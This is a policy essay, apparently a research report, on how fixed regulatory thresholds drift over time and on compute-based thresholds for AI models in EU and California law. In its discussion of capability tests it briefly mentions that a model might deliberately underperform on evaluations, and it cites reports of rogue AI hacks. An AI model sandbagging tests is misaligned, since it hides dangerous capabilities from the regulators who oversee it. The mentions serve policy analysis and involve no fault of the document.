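The early results were close to the forecast. Kumar and Manning's method gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and Epoch had found 24. By mid-2025, Epoch listed 33, plus 22 more that it thought were probably below the threshold but might be above it. The forecast for the end of 2025 was 45.

Many of these estimates are rough. Epoch labels ten of the 33 as speculative. It put Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, a range that covers almost the whole gap between the European and American thresholds. In Epoch's wider database, a speculative estimate can be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction. Epoch has not published a newer list, and secondary counts from spring 2026 conflict.

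Epoch's May 2025 forecast for models above 10^26 FLOP resembles Kumar and Manning's. Epoch expected around 30 notable models by the start of 2027, or about 10 if investment stalled and 80 if it boomed, and over 200 by 2030. It counted only models with a new main training run, so a model and its later refinements counted once. In mid-2025, Epoch listed only two models above 10^26 FLOP: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

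Such forecasts may turn out too high. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them much less. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, which reported the statement, adds that these included models at the forefront of AI capability (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). McCandlish also said that outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's compute. Estimates based on test scores are likely to make this error, because a developer with unusually efficient methods can reach a given score with less compute.

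Other developers have continued to increase training compute. Epoch AI gives about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, the largest training run in an undated summary of its data. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a *New York Times* figure of nearly 10^27 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If that is right, a frontier-connected threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would now be nearly 10^26, and it would also not cover most of the year's Claude models.

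### Capable models below the line

As the compute used to train models grows, a fixed threshold comes to cover too many of them. Better training methods make it cover too few, since a newer model below the threshold can match or surpass an older one above it. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds every year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would match a 10^26 FLOP model from about two years earlier.

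Training after the main run is an important cause. Reasoning training teaches a finished language model to work through problems step by step, and it can add a lot of ability for little extra compute. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built on top of it with less than 10 percent more compute:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1, at its highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 48% | 77% |
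| MATH Level 5, hard competition mathematics | 50% | 95% |

Epoch judged that using the same extra compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. Some of o1's gain came from the model thinking for longer when it answers, which training compute does not measure. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent after reasoning training that used about a fifth as much compute as its pre-training.

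Europe's and California's thresholds both include compute used after the main training run, but they count every operation equally. In 2025, Epoch reported that the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. A developer can now get a strong model with less total compute. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without such training.

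Other methods shift compute to where the rules may not count it. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one, and the rules typically count only the small model's own training. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with 3 percent of its training compute. Developers also use large models to write training text for new ones. The EU Act counts the compute used for this, but the 2023 American order did not. Even a perfect count of training compute would not reflect the tools a model can use in a product, such as web search or code execution.

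A larger training run does not guarantee a better model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

McCandlish said that relying only on the 10^26 threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI. The compute threshold may not be the only reason, because the California law also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Anthropic presumably still has to publish a safety framework in California, since that duty falls on any large company with at least one model above the threshold. Its models below the threshold are exempt from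 the duties that apply to each model separately.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

### Small companies, universities and firms that modify models

The AI equivalent of the restaurant owner who must file a cash report would be a small company, a university laboratory or a firm that adapts someone else's model. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, warned in October 2026 that a draft federal bill with a 10^25 FLOP threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). He later said the threshold was about a hundredth of the training compute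 of the leading models and could disadvantage smaller developers (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)).

Sacks and McCandlish can both be right about the numbers. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the compute used in the largest training run, and some of the most capable models were trained with an amount between the two. Raising the threshold would exempt more small developers, but also more of these models.

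The cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP is also falling. Epoch finds that the computing power per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. If chip rental costs have fallen at the same rate, Clark's $10.4 million training run would cost roughly $4 million by late 2026. Many start-ups could afford that, though the figure excludes salaries and preliminary experiments.

So far, few ordinary parties have crossed the threshold. The 33 models on Epoch's mid-2025 list came from 12 developers, none of them universities. Most were large companies such as Google, Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and the oil company Aramco, or well-funded AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The closest to small firms were Mistral in France and Inflection in the United States, both start-ups that had raised large sums.

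In Europe, too, most firms that modify models avoid a developer's duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm generally takes on those duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. California's law is less clear, because it adds later training to the compute of the original run. A small firm that lightly adapts an open model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP might therefore count as a frontier developer, although the revenue test would exempt it from the heaviest duties.

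Clark predicted in 2024 that the EU would have to regulate "far more companies/AI systems" than it expected when it drafted the law. The Act gives no expected number, but the prediction has held up well for models, since the number above the EU's compute threshold grew from four at the end of 2023 to at least 33 by mid-2025. It has not yet come true for companies, because a dozen developers is still a small group and some may not offer their models in Europe. Clark also guessed that Mistral Large had crossed the threshold, and Epoch later estimated its training compute at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above it.

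## Why some thresholds are adjusted and others are not

Growth changed what all nine of these fixed thresholds covered. Governments corrected one within four years but have left others unchanged for half a century.

| Threshold | Year set | Target group | Cause of growth | Coverage then and now | Who can change it | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US income tax brackets | In force by 1967 | Taxpayers at each income level | Inflation, real growth | Marginal rate of 30% or more: 2.5% of taxable returns in 1967, 20.6% in 1979 | Congress | Indexed from 1985, after 18 years |
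| Alternative minimum tax exemption | 1993 | High earners who avoided tax | Inflation, cuts in the regular tax | 470,000 taxpayers in 1993, 4 million in 2009, about 200,000 now | Congress | Patches from 2001, indexed in 2013, after 20 years |
| Cash reports | 1972 | Not recorded | Inflation | 12.9 million reports in 2002, 20.9 million in 2023 | Treasury | None after 54 years |
| $600 payment reports | 1954 | People with enough income to owe tax | Inflation | No count over time | Congress | Raised to $2,000 from 2026, after 72 years, then indexed |
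| Tax on Social Security benefits | 1983 | Better-off retirees at first, most retirees later | Inflation, real growth | 10% of beneficiaries in 1984, 49% in 2014 | Congress | None after 43 years |
| UK income tax thresholds | Frozen in 2021 | None named | Inflation, real growth | Upper rates: 15% of taxpayers in 2021-22, 24% expected in 2030-31 | Ministers, through the Finance Bill | Indexing due to resume in 2031, after ten years |
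| Accredited investor tests | 1982 | People able to judge and bear risk | Inflation, real growth, retirement accounts | 1.8% of households in 1983, 18.5% in 2022 | SEC | Main home excluded in 2011, amounts unchanged after 44 years |
| Merger notices | 1976 | The 150 or so largest mergers a year | Inflation, growth, merger booms | 861 in 1979, 4,926 in 2000, 2,006 in 2025 | Congress | Reset in 2001, after 25 years, and indexed from 2005 |
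| Computer export limits | 1996 | Foreign weapons programs | Faster chips | Top commercial machines in 1996, an Apple desktop in 1999 | President, after notice to Congress | First of several resets announced in 1999, after three and a half years |

### Revenue already in the forecast

Money is the obvious explanation for why tax thresholds are left unindexed. Congress judges the cost of a bill against a baseline, a ten-year forecast of revenue and spending that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares on the assumption that current laws generally stay in place. If a threshold is fixed, the baseline includes the extra revenue that inflation will bring in, so a bill to index the threshold appears to lose that revenue.

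Suppose a tax takes 10 percent of income above $100,000, and a million people each earn $120,000 and owe $2,000. If pay and prices both rise by 3 percent a year, after ten years each will earn about $161,300 and owe $6,127. With an indexed threshold, each would owe $2,688, which would buy what $2,000 buys today. Nobody would get a tax cut in real terms, but the official estimate would show a revenue loss from indexing of $3.4 billion in the tenth year and about $18 billion over the decade.

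The minimum tax worked this way on a much larger scale. Holtz-Eakin (2005) testified that CBO's baseline already included about $645 billion in revenue from the tax for 2005 to 2015. According to CBO's January 2010 brief on the tax, Congress's patches had in effect indexed the exemption since 2001, but making that practice permanent still counted as a $447 billion revenue loss through 2019.

In June 2025 the Joint Committee on Taxation (2025) estimated that extending the higher minimum-tax exemptions, which were due to expire, would lose $1,369 billion in revenue over a decade. Two days earlier, it had estimated that the same provision would raise $6 billion. The earlier estimate used a "current policy" baseline, which assumed the expiring tax cuts would continue. Extending the exemptions therefore counted as costing nothing, and the estimate included only the effect of a faster phase-out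 for high earners. Fortune (2025) reported that the whole Senate bill would add nearly $3.3 trillion to deficits on the usual baseline and $507.6 billion on the current policy baseline, which Republicans had requested.

The usual baseline departs from current law in some respects. *Answers to Questions for the Record* (CBO, 2026) explains that a 1985 statute requires CBO to assume that most large spending programs will continue after they expire, and to raise agencies' yearly budgets with inflation. The required exceptions do not include a similar adjustment for fixed tax thresholds. Raising a tax threshold with inflation therefore counts as a loss of revenue, even though raising an agency's budget with inflation counts as no change.

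The lost-revenue explanation fits the tax on Social Security benefits and the British freeze, since official forecasts in both countries depend on the revenue. It fits poorly with the 1981 decision to index income tax brackets, which was one of the most expensive corrections in the table and which Congress kept even when deficits grew. It also cannot explain why the thresholds for the cash report and the investor tests have not been raised, because raising them would cost the government little or nothing in tax.

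Budget scoring seems better at explaining why corrections come late or leave things out. *Why Are Only Some Tax Breaks Adjusted for Inflation*, a column in Financial Advisor, says that inflation adjustments are usually the first thing cut when Congress negotiates a tax bill. Its examples include the $3,000 limit on deducting investment losses, from 1978, and the $25 limit on deducting business gifts, from 1962.

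### Agencies and firms that gain from drift

Banks pay to file cash reports, but investigators get them free, and most of the agencies that GAO surveyed opposed a higher threshold. Merger notices create more work for officials, who have 30 days to decide whether to look further into a deal. This extra work may have made it easier to exempt smaller mergers in 2001.

The IRS doesn't fit this explanation well, because it repeatedly delayed the $600 threshold for payment platforms, which would have brought it free data. It probably did so because the forms would also have gone to taxpayers, and having to explain them to the many who asked would have made the data less attractive.

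Private groups can also gain from an outdated threshold. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) argues that people who benefit from an outdated rule have strong reasons to block any update, and that blocking is easier than legislating and harder for the public to trace. The accredited investor tests fit this argument well, since companies that raise private money want the larger pool of investors.

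Organized interests do not seem to fully explain which thresholds are adjusted, because some well-organized groups hurt by drift have not gotten quick corrections. Computer makers got them, but banks have complained about the cash report for years without getting one. Members of Congress raised their own campaign money under a limit of $1,000 per donor for each candidate, and they took 26 years to index it. Inflation cut the limit's value by more than two-thirds between 1976 and 2002, according to *Litigating Policy Drift* (2023). Opposition from beneficiaries may explain why the investor tests have not been updated, but the campaign limit suggests that neglect alone can delay an update for about as long.

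### Sudden bills and gradual ones

Corrections often come when many people are about to receive an unwelcome bill or form at once. CBO estimated that without another patch for 2010, the minimum tax would have spread in a single year to one in six taxpayers, at an average cost of $3,900 each, and Congress passed the patch. Under the $600 threshold, millions of people would have received platform forms in a single season, and Congress repealed the threshold before it took effect.

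Whether a threshold is adjusted depends less on how many people it covers than on how suddenly that number grows. About half of Social Security beneficiaries now face tax on their benefits, but between 1984 and 2014 the share rose by only about 1.3 percentage points a year. Few people started paying in any one year, and most of those already paying had got used to the tax. Income tax brackets in the 1970s were an intermediate case. McClelland notes that the 30 percent bracket for single people began at $15,000 in both January 1979 and December 1981, although prices had risen 37 percent in between. The $10,000 cash threshold lost value at about 4 percent a year, which is easy to ignore.

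Galvin and Hacker suggest that gradual drift provokes little protest because voters who object to it have to compare what happened with what would have happened if lawmakers had updated the rule, which is a complicated claim to campaign on. Voters can object to a form they receive in the mail without making that comparison.

Publicity alone is not enough to get a threshold adjusted, since three governments in a row have kept or extended the well-publicized British freeze. A threshold can also be adjusted without much public attention, as when Congress raised and indexed the merger threshold, which hardly anyone outside large companies and their law firms would have noticed.

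### The power to change a figure and the duty to change it

Congress sets five of the nine figures in the table and has corrected four of them. The Treasury and the SEC can each change one figure on their own, but neither has raised its dollar amounts. This is unexpected, because an agency that can change a number by regulation should be able to keep it up to date more easily than a legislature can.

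Some thresholds, however, have been adjusted without a new law. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation raised and indexed its own thresholds in 2025. The computer export limits changed fastest when the president could act alone, and the waiting period that Congress added in 1997 slowed later changes.

A threshold can fall behind inflation even when the president has the power to change it. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews rules with a yearly economic effect of $100 million or more. The Environmental Law Institute's *Regulation* traces that figure to an order President Carter issued in 1978, and puts its inflation-adjusted equivalent at $363 million. Legal Planet's *Bracket Creep at OIRA* (2022) points out that the office therefore has to review many rules it would once have ignored, and that the president could fix this more easily than Congress could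 fix the same figure in a related statute. President Biden raised the figure to $200 million in 2023, but President Trump revoked the change in 2025.

Whether someone has a duty to adjust a threshold seems to matter more, as the SEC's different treatment of its accredited investor and qualified client amounts suggests. The SEC also adjusts the limits for crowdfunding and for "emerging growth companies" (newer public companies that face lighter rules) because a 2012 statute requires it to, according to the SEC's *Inflation Adjustments Under Titles I and III of the JOBS Act* (2022).

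Courts seldom intervene when agencies and legislatures do not. *Litigating Policy Drift* argues that drift is hard to challenge because no single decision injures anyone, judges like clear numerical rules, and officials can deny that they intended the result. One of its examples is a $200 federal tax on machine guns and certain other weapons. The tax was prohibitive in 1934 but had lost about 95 percent of its real value by 2023.

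### Laws that adjust dollar amounts by default

Civil penalties, the fines that agencies impose for breaking federal rules, are one large class of fixed amounts that Congress has dealt with together. They are not thresholds, but inflation erodes them in the same way, which benefits violators. The Federal Civil Penalties Inflation Adjustment Act of 1990 at first only required agencies to report on their penalties. In 1996 Congress ordered agencies to adjust them at least every four years.

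*Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties for Inflation* (Copeland, 2008) describes how the 1996 rules worked badly. Congress capped the first increase at 10 percent. The maximum fine for having a gun at an airport checkpoint had been $1,000 since 1958 and would have needed to be $5,277 to keep its value, but the cap meant the agency could raise it only to $1,100. A rounding rule then delayed the next increase. For penalties between $1,000 and $10,000, agencies had to round each increase to the nearest $1,000, so a calculated increase of less than $500 became zero. A $1,100 penalty could not rise until prices had gone up by 45 percent, which takes about 15 years at 2.5 percent inflation.

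Nobody supervised the process either, and some agencies had not made their first adjustment by 2003. The law also exempted 238 penalties, including those for tax and workplace safety violations.

In 2015 Congress required agencies to raise civil penalties once to catch up with inflation, and then to adjust them every year. Agencies multiply each penalty by the ratio of consumer prices in one October to those in the October before. The multiplier for 2025 was 1.02598, according to the White House budget office (OMB 2024), so a $10,000 penalty rose to about $10,260. Agencies do not have to ask for public comment, and GAO checks their work. GAO's *Civil Monetary Penalties* (2026) found that 47 of 49 agencies had met all the requirements for 2025. The Department of Health and Human Services had not published new amounts for its 340 penalties by the end of the year, and the Labor Department's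 financial report was late.

The formula could not be applied for 2026 because the government shutdown in the fall of 2025 kept the statistics bureau from producing a price index for that October. An automatic rule needs a fallback for missing data, but the law specifies October and provides no substitute, so *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (Vought, 2026) told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts. The problem may return, since the 2027 adjustment would normally measure the price change from the same missing month.

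The penalty law also partly supports the revenue explanation, because higher fines raise revenue. A federal review in the 1990s predicted that adjusting fines would raise nearly $200 million over six years, so Congress could index them without paying for it elsewhere. But Congress still exempts penalties in the tax code from adjustment, even though GAO estimated that adjusting just four of them would have raised at least $38 million a year.

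Other statutes adjust groups of figures on a schedule. Many dollar amounts in bankruptcy law change every three years, according to FindLaw's *Adjustment of dollar amounts*. Federal purchasing thresholds change every five years, a requirement that the Department of Defense's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Inflation Adjustment of Acquisition-Related Thresholds* (2015) implemented. Congress doesn't have to decide on each number separately, so a figure can keep its real value without a group pushing for it.

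### What nine cases cannot show

A limited search found no systematic count of how many dollar amounts in statutes are indexed, or of how long the others stay fixed. Even for civil penalties, GAO notes that no complete database shows which agencies can impose them.

The closest evidence concerns government salaries. *That Time of the Year Again* (2026) finds that where governments revise pay at their own discretion, real pay falls between revisions and then recovers in jumps. In Bangladesh, it fell by about 5.6 percent a year between revisions. This pattern would arise if every revision took roughly the same political effort regardless of its size, because governments would then wait until the gap was large. The merger reset and the computer export limits look similar. But public employees notice their pay every month and can strike, so thresholds without such a group pushing for revision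 may go unadjusted for longer.

The nine cases also have a selection problem. People wrote about these thresholds because they drifted or because someone feared they would. There are no hearings or audits about a fixed threshold that still covers its target group, and few about one that Congress updates every few years. The table therefore cannot show how often fixed thresholds drift, and it probably exaggerates how far a typical one drifts. Galvin and Hacker acknowledge that all of their main cases also involve drift.

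Comparing the cases is safer, but nine cases are too few to separate five explanations that often apply together. A better test would start from a list of fixed amounts drawn up before anyone knew what would happen to them. Sanders and Greene came close to making one in 1980, when they identified about 80 sections of the tax code that contained a fixed sum. Tracing those sums to the present would show how many Congress indexed, reset, repealed or left unchanged.

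## Choosing a compute threshold that stays on the most advanced developers

Adjusting a money threshold for inflation keeps its real value constant. Training compute has no comparable index, because each year developers get a more capable model from the same number of operations. Lawmakers therefore have to choose whether a compute threshold should hold constant the number of developers it covers or the level of capability at which the rules begin.

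### Constant coverage or constant capability

A threshold has to rise as fast as the largest training runs grow if it is to keep covering only the leading developers. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that the compute used for leading models grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2010 and May 2024. The threshold would instead have to fall as training methods improve if the aim were to keep covering the same level of capability. The article cites estimates that better algorithms contribute as much as a doubling of compute every nine months, which would halve the compute needed for a given result in that time.

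Suppose a law starts with a threshold equal to the largest training run, at 10^25 FLOP, and the largest run then grows 4.5-fold a year:

| Years later | Threshold for constant coverage (the largest run) | Fixed threshold | Threshold for constant capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 9.1 × 10^26 | 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^23 |

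After three years, the largest training run uses 91 times as much compute as the fixed threshold, and the ratio reaches 100 a few weeks later. By then, the other two thresholds differ by a factor of about 1,500. The fixed threshold achieves neither aim, because it covers many developers far behind the leaders but exempts new models as capable as one that would have taken 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train at the start.

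The EU AI Act seems meant to cover whichever models are the most advanced at any given time. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that lawmakers would have named a date if they had meant the "most advanced" models of a particular moment. On that reading, the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has to rise as the most advanced models are trained with more compute.

### Older capabilities can still be dangerous

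A threshold tied to the frontier would soon exempt new models as capable as ones it once covered, but a model does not become safer because a larger one exists. If officials had good reason to test a model for help with biological weapons last year, they have the same reason to test an equally capable model this year, unless something else has changed.

If a threshold is set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, today's largest model used ten times the threshold. Each year the threshold rises 4.5-fold, while the compute needed to match today's model falls by a factor of 2.5. Together these changes shrink the gap by a factor of about 11 a year, so after roughly 11 months another developer could match today's largest model without crossing the threshold. That developer might also have less experience with safety testing than the company that first built such a model.

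Heim and Koessler argue that algorithmic progress sets only an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall, because the same capability may do less harm later as society adapts. If a model can find flaws in software, for example, companies can use it to fix them before less careful developers catch up. The Institute for Law & AI's article similarly suggests that the first developers of a capability can give others time to prepare defenses.

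Eleven months may be long enough to repair software but not to prepare for a new pathogen. Adaptation can also fail, because a model may help attackers more than defenders, or more people may try to misuse it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a recent open letter to EU leaders, which argues that the latest models acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities in 2026 and that AI systems attacked European computer systems. It is therefore better to raise a threshold once there is evidence of adaptation than to raise it automatically.

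Another reply is that officials can properly examine only a limited number of models. As a rough guide, Kumar and Manning's forecast implies about 15 new models a year in each tenfold band of compute. In the third year of the example above, a frontier-connected threshold at a tenth of the largest run would cover about 15 new models, the fixed threshold about 29, and the constant-capability threshold about 47. The last figure is probably too low, because their database misses many smaller models. An agency could read a short notice about each of 47 models, but it would need far more experts to test them all thoroughly. The reply is therefore much stronger against demanding duties than against simple notification.

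Defenders of a rising threshold also point out that older models remain subject to other laws. The EU Act requires documentation and a copyright policy for all general-purpose models, whatever their training compute, and has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as in hiring or credit. Heim and Koessler think most AI requirements should not depend on compute at all. But merger control suggests that such laws work less well when nobody has to notify the government, since American agencies seldom challenge unreported deals.

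The strength of the objection depends on what the rule requires. A threshold that moves with the frontier makes sense if developers must test for dangers nobody has seen before, since those are most likely to appear there first. But if developers must protect a model already known to be dangerous, that duty should last as long as the danger does, so a single moving threshold cannot work for both duties.

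Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes a compromise for the testing duty. Regulators would set the threshold just below the next generation of models and raise it only if tests of that generation found nothing dangerous. The article leaves open what should happen once a dangerous capability spreads to smaller models.

### The case against counting compute

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, treats the choice between the two aims as a reason to abandon compute thresholds for regulating models. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in Hyperdimensional in spring 2024, he argued that a threshold that rose with the frontier would cover only the largest companies, which already took safety seriously, while smaller ones would soon reach the same capabilities. A fixed threshold, he argued, would eventually bring much of the industry under government oversight.

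Ball also contrasts compute with bank size. Larger banks face stricter rules, but banks still want to grow. Compute costs money, so AI developers already want to use less of it, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP supports the prediction about efficiency, though it does not show that the company was trying to avoid regulation.

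The claim about the largest companies is weaker. Even if they all test their models, a legal duty lets the government check the results and keeps a company from dropping the tests when competition intensifies. Heim and Koessler argued for covering models at the frontier partly because companies' own safety claims need to be verified.

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), from Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, makes a related argument. It points out that Cohere's Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM, which has 22 times as many parameters. BLOOM was older, so the comparison mainly shows progress over time and is weaker evidence about whether compute separates strong models from weak ones of the same generation. Cohere's point that risk depends on how people use a model is harder to answer. A model that searches a historical archive poses different risks from a similar one that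 summarizes hospital patients' notes, even if both took the same compute to train.

Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but defend it as an initial filter that is easy to apply. They argue that crossing the threshold should lead to notification and testing, and that the test results should determine which safeguards a model needs. The Institute for Law & AI's article also treats a threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny and recommends a mechanism for updating it.

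Transformer adds that critics who want to regulate dangerous capabilities directly still need some way to decide which models to test. Testing every new model would be expensive and hurt start-ups the most. Cohere partly accepts this in its recommendations, which include both supplementing compute with other measures and replacing it.

One of those measures could be the number of people who use a model. A study for the European Commission's research service proposes it as an indicator of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. Counting users would identify widely used models that a compute threshold misses, but only after their release.

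Part of the defense is now outdated. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, because later training usually added about 1 percent to the total, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of for a general model. A rule that followed their advice today would leave out the compute used for reasoning training.

### Five designs

| Design | Who measures | How developers could game it | Legal certainty | Past case |
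|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold that an agency can revise | Developers, with checks by the agency | Train just below it | High between revisions | The $10,000 cash report, which the Treasury could have changed since 1972 |
| Fixed schedule of increases | Developers, with checks by the agency | Delay a training run until the next increase | High for years ahead | The British tax freeze, which also relied on forecasts |
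| Frontier-connected threshold | An agency that tracks the largest run | Exaggerate the largest run | Low, unless the agency publishes the figure in advance | Merger thresholds, which follow national output |
| Added test of revenue or training cost | Accountants for revenue, developers for cost | Train in a company with little revenue, or understate costs | High for revenue, lower for cost | The company-size tests for mergers |
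| Capability test after a compute filter | Developers or independent testers | Choose easy tests, or have the model underperform | Low until training ends | The proposed exam for accredited investors |

All five designs still count compute, so they depend on honest figures. Ball warned in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (2024) that developers might hide a large run by splitting it among several data centers, though Ball was more concerned about unknown actors than about the leading companies. Transformer replied that a company willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model was unlikely to risk lying to the government about it. The open letter that Uuk describes nonetheless includes a request that the EU build the capacity to verify developers' compute figures, since the EU's most demanding rules depend on what developers declare.

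Unlike a formula, an agency revising the threshold can take account of new evidence about danger as well as the growth of compute. But it has to act quickly. Heim and Koessler recommend examining a compute threshold at least every couple of months, whereas the Treasury has not changed the cash threshold in 54 years.

California's SB 53 provides for a yearly review of its definitions, but the review leads only to recommendations, and any change to the compute threshold would have to come from the legislature. The accredited investor tests are a discouraging precedent, since three required reviews have left their dollar amounts unchanged.

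Lawmakers could write a **fixed schedule** of increases into the law. Developers would then know the threshold years before a training run, and nobody would have to estimate how much compute is used at the frontier. The risk is that lawmakers misjudge how fast training runs will grow. Suppose the threshold starts at a tenth of the largest run and rises 4.5-fold a year, but the largest run grows only 2.5-fold a year. After three years the threshold would be at 58 percent of the largest run. After four it would exceed the largest run and cover no models.

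Such a slowdown is possible, because money, chips and the difficulty of coordinating so many processors could all limit the largest runs. The British freeze shows how wrong a multi-year plan can be even about inflation, which economists have much more practice forecasting than the growth of training compute.

A **frontier-connected threshold** moves with the compute used to train the most advanced models. It keeps the number of covered models roughly steady without a forecast, but a company cannot plan around a threshold that depends on a competitor's secret figures. The agency would have to collect those figures in confidence and publish a threshold for future training runs, much as the Federal Trade Commission publishes thresholds for future mergers.

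A yearly notice would be too slow. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would fall to a forty-fifth of the largest run by the end of the year. With quarterly notices, it would fall only to about a fifteenth before the next update.

A single unusually large training run could also raise the threshold for everyone. If the largest run used 10^27 FLOP and the next largest used 2 × 10^26, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest would be 10^26. Without that run, it would be 2 × 10^25. Basing the threshold on the third- or fourth-largest run would reduce this problem and make it harder for one company to exempt others by exaggerating its own compute.

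The US "diffusion rule" of January 2025, which limited exports of AI chips and models, used a different relative test: it exempted models less powerful than the best one that anyone could download. The government rescinded the rule later that year. Officials had earlier done something similar with export limits on computers, raising them when fast machines became widely available. In both cases the argument is that controlling something achieves little once everyone can get it, which holds even if the thing remains dangerous.

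Cohere proposes a threshold based on performance instead, covering models that score in the upper percentiles on regularly updated tests. A fixed percentile covers more models as the total grows. The top 5 percent is 10 models out of 200, but 50 out of 1,000. Adding many weak models would therefore bring more of the strong ones under the rules.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, adjusted for inflation. Hyperdimensional notes that a cost test raises the effective compute threshold over time, because a dollar buys more compute each year.

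A cost test does not raise the compute threshold nearly fast enough to keep up with the frontier. At Clark's early 2024 prices, and without failed runs, $100 million paid for about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If computing power per dollar grows 49 percent a year and the dollar threshold rises 3 percent a year with inflation, the compute it buys grows about 53 percent a year. The largest run in the example grows 350 percent a year. A cost test that started at the frontier would fall to a hundredth of it in 4.3 years, while a fixed compute threshold would do so in 3.1 years. A cost test corrects for developers getting more compute per dollar, but not for their spending more on each large run.

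The revenue tests in the newer state laws are meant to spare small companies. California's $500 million threshold is not indexed to inflation, but in the short run the growth of AI companies matters more. A start-up with $60 million in revenue that doubles every year would cross the threshold in just over three years, and raising the threshold by 3 percent a year would hardly change that date.

Revenue is easy to check, but it is a weak indicator of danger because a well-funded company can train a very large model before it has many customers. The company-size tests in merger law can similarly miss start-ups with few assets.

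**Capability tests.** Regulators could set a low compute threshold, require tests of every model above it, and apply the strictest duties only to models with dangerous capabilities. This design comes closest to keeping capability constant, but its measurements are the least reliable. Heim and Koessler explain that it is easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, and that small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change the model's answers. Developers could also choose favorable tests, and a model might deliberately underperform (sandbagging).

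The compute threshold for testing would still have to fall over time, or capable models trained with less compute would never be tested. Like the proposed investor exam, a capability test measures only part of the risk. It doesn't measure how many people will use a model or how well others can defend against it.

Regulators could instead set the threshold in effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better methods. If a developer uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP and its methods are five times as efficient as those of a reference model, the effective compute is 10^26 FLOP. A fixed threshold in this unit would correspond to the same level of capability as methods improve, so regulators would not have to keep revising it. But the factor of five depends on which test researchers use to compare the models, and calculating it may require trade secrets. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that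 regulators not use effective compute yet.

### Europe's power to change its threshold

The EU chose a fixed threshold that an agency can revise. *Article 51* of the AI Act directs the European Commission, rather than merely allowing it, to amend the figure "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art." The Commission can do this through a delegated act, which doesn't require reopening the law. But the article sets no deadline and leaves the Commission to judge when a change is necessary.

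The article also gives little guidance on whether to raise or lower the threshold. It mentions algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as reasons for a change. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms can justify a lower threshold, because a given amount of compute produces a more capable model. Cheaper hardware lets more companies reach the threshold without making a model at that level any more dangerous, so it is mainly a reason to raise the threshold and limit the burden on those companies. Heim and Koessler consider better knowledge of which models are risky the most important reason to revise the figure, but the article does not mention it.

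France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported a revision, and wanted a way to rebut the presumption that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk. The EU AI Act already lets developers contest that presumption, so the experts probably wanted a clearer or stronger procedure. The Commission planned to brief governments in September 2025.

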